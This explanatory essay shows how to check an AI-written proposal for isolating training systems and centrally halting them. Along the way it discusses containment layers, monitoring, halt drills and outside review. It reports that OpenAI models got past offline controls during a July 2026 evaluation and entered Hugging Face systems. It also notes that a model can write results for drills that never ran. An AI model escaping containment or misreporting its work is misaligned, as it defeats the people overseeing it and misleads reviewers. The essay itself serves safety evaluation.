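Someone with only one proposal can't run this experiment, but they can still check the proposal. In an invented example, a model with the veteran researcher's persona proposes a "Sovereign Isolation Fabric" that will "guarantee the containment of superintelligent systems". Its two recommendations are to remove live internet access from the systems that train AI models and to let a central team halt all of those systems.

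The first check is to restate the threat and the claim without the proposal's vocabulary. The threat is that a model in training reaches computers outside the company and does damage before anyone stops it. The claim is that removing the connection to those computers makes this less likely, and that a central halt limits how long the damage can continue. The restatement leaves out the guarantee about superintelligence because neither recommendation supports it.

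An engineer who reads only the restatement should be able to say what would change in the data centre. If the engineer has to invent the mechanism, the proposal only looked like a plan. In the study by Si and colleagues, one participant found an idea so vague that they had to fill in the method themselves, and the researchers ended the project.

### Searching papers and current practice

A search for earlier work quickly settles whether the proposal is new. OpenAI reported both measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Reuters had reported the ban on internet access during training almost four weeks earlier, in a story KSL published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Someone who searched only academic papers could have missed both reports.

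OpenAI's version is also much more detailed, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI isolates models in three layers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these barriers. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models produce. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job.

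OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt, a separate system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt also stops output if Control Room itself fails. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into their own program.

The persona's proposal is therefore not new, but it could still be useful to a company that has neither measure. At this point in the test, a common sign of imitation is a new name for an old practice, often with references that don't exist or don't support the claim.

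If the model's training data ended before these reports appeared, it may have worked out the idea itself or found it in older security practice. Working it out would be some evidence of ability, even though the idea isn't new. Asking the model whether it has seen a document is unreliable. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* relied on such answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported recognising a paper that came out after the model's release. A commenter suggested asking the model for as many details of the paper as it can recall, and comparing them with the guesses of a model that couldn't have seen it.

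### Assumptions and a result that would refute the claim

The two recommendations reduce the threat only under several assumptions:

- The isolation covers every connection, including any that nobody remembers.
- Monitoring notices when the isolation fails.
- Somebody, or an automatic rule, decides quickly to halt the system.
- The halt works even when other systems have failed.
- Serious damage takes longer than detection, decision and halt together.

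OpenAI has already seen some of these assumptions fail. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, its models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI concluded from this that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models.

A smaller incident on 20 September is relevant to the last assumption. A model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. It is unclear how much of that time was spent deciding what to do and how much was spent stopping the job. Halting the job faster would shorten only the second part, so the persona's proposal would also need a rule for who decides and when.

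Imitation research often has an assumptions section that leaves out the important ones. Almost any project could include "We assume adequate funding and cooperation." "We assume that the isolation remains intact" is worse, because it assumes what the proposal is supposed to achieve.

The next check is to name a result that would refute each claim. One confirmed connection from a training job to an outside computer would refute the isolation claim. For the halt claim, the result might be any job that still produces output 60 seconds after the order. Both claims are narrow and concern a particular system. "Isolation makes it safe to train any future model" is much broader, and no result available today could establish it.

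The persona might instead have written that a year without incidents would confirm the design, while an incident would show the need to adopt it more widely. This would not test the proposal, even though it sounds like an evaluation plan, because either outcome would count in the proposal's favour.

### Fixing the test and running it on new cases

Before the first drill, the testers should write down which version of the system they will test, on which jobs, how many times, and what counts as a failure. This prevents them from raising the 60-second limit after seeing a 70-second halt, or from calling a failed drill a rehearsal. Anthropic's automated researchers similarly had to describe each method before seeing its results.

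The number of drills determines how strong a claim the results can support. If all $n$ drills succeed, the highest failure rate $q$ that is still reasonably consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05$$

After 20 successful drills, the halt could still fail as often as 14% of the time. After 300, that limit falls to about 1%. Both limits apply only to conditions like those in the drills, so they don't cover a system that seeks out conditions under which the halt fails.

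A language model may not be the best author of the test plan, with or without a persona. In *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, seven models saw only the main finding of each of four safety papers and proposed the missing experiments. With up to 64 proposals each, the models together recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well on every paper as the newer Claude Fable 5, so using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Four papers are a small sample, and the published experiments aren't the only good ones. Still, a plan with more models and settings can look thorough but omit the one control that would expose a false result.

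The testers should then run the drills on held-out cases. Someone who didn't design the system should choose types of training job that the designers never used, call for a halt at unannounced times, and include drills in which a supporting system is out of service. These drills need only harmless jobs in a test environment. They show whether the design works beyond its author's examples, as the held-out tests in Anthropic's August study were meant to do.

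The testers should also measure how much the isolation hinders the company's work. For example, tasks that train a model to search the web need an offline substitute for it. If the substitute is so poor that researchers keep asking for exceptions, the isolation may pass every drill and still protect very little of the company's actual work.

A model can also write a results section for drills that never took place. Averages and error bars in the text are not evidence that the drills were run. A reviewer can usually catch this by asking for the original logs and having someone repeat a few drills.

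### Review by people outside the project

The people who built and tested the system probably share its blind spots. OpenAI now has outside organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules for disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. Such reviews can find real problems. According to KSL, METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

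The persona's proposal needs at least two kinds of reviewer. A network engineer can judge whether the isolation is complete, and someone who has handled security incidents can judge whether people would order a halt in time. Baig and colleagues recommend matching reviewers to their narrower areas of expertise, because many disagreements in their study came from different expectations about how a technique would perform. A general alignment researcher may know no more than the model about how long an incident team takes to act.

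A reviewer can often judge a proposal by how its author responds to objections. Suppose the reviewer points out that the isolation ends when staff start using a model in their daily work. A real revision limits the claim to training or adds protection for that later stage. An imitation tends to add another named layer and leave the original claim unchanged. A model can keep adding layers indefinitely, so someone should record after each round which claim changed and why.

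### When no safe test exists

The drills can show that a halt works on today's systems, but not that it will work on a much more capable model trying to avoid it. Nobody should create that situation to test this.

The proposal should then claim only what the drills showed, such as "All 300 drills on the current system stopped within 60 seconds." The drills support only a small part of the prediction "This design contains advanced AI." OpenAI takes a similar position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an aspiration, partly because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

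Reviewers should also record their disagreements instead of averaging them. If one engineer gives the halt a 90% chance of working on the next generation of models and another gives it 40%, the average of 65% describes neither opinion and hides the reason for the gap. It is more useful to write down both estimates before any discussion, along with what would change each engineer's mind. A drill can settle a disagreement about how quickly staff would notice a problem, but if the engineers disagree about what a future model will be able to do, the record should show that the question is still open.

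After these checks, the persona's text serves as a starting point for human work. In this example, the checks turned up two questions missing from the proposal. The first is what should replace isolation when a model leaves the research environment. OpenAI's staff use models that can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and at that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. The second is how to act sooner after noticing a problem. A researcher could start by finding out what happened during those two and a half hours in September.
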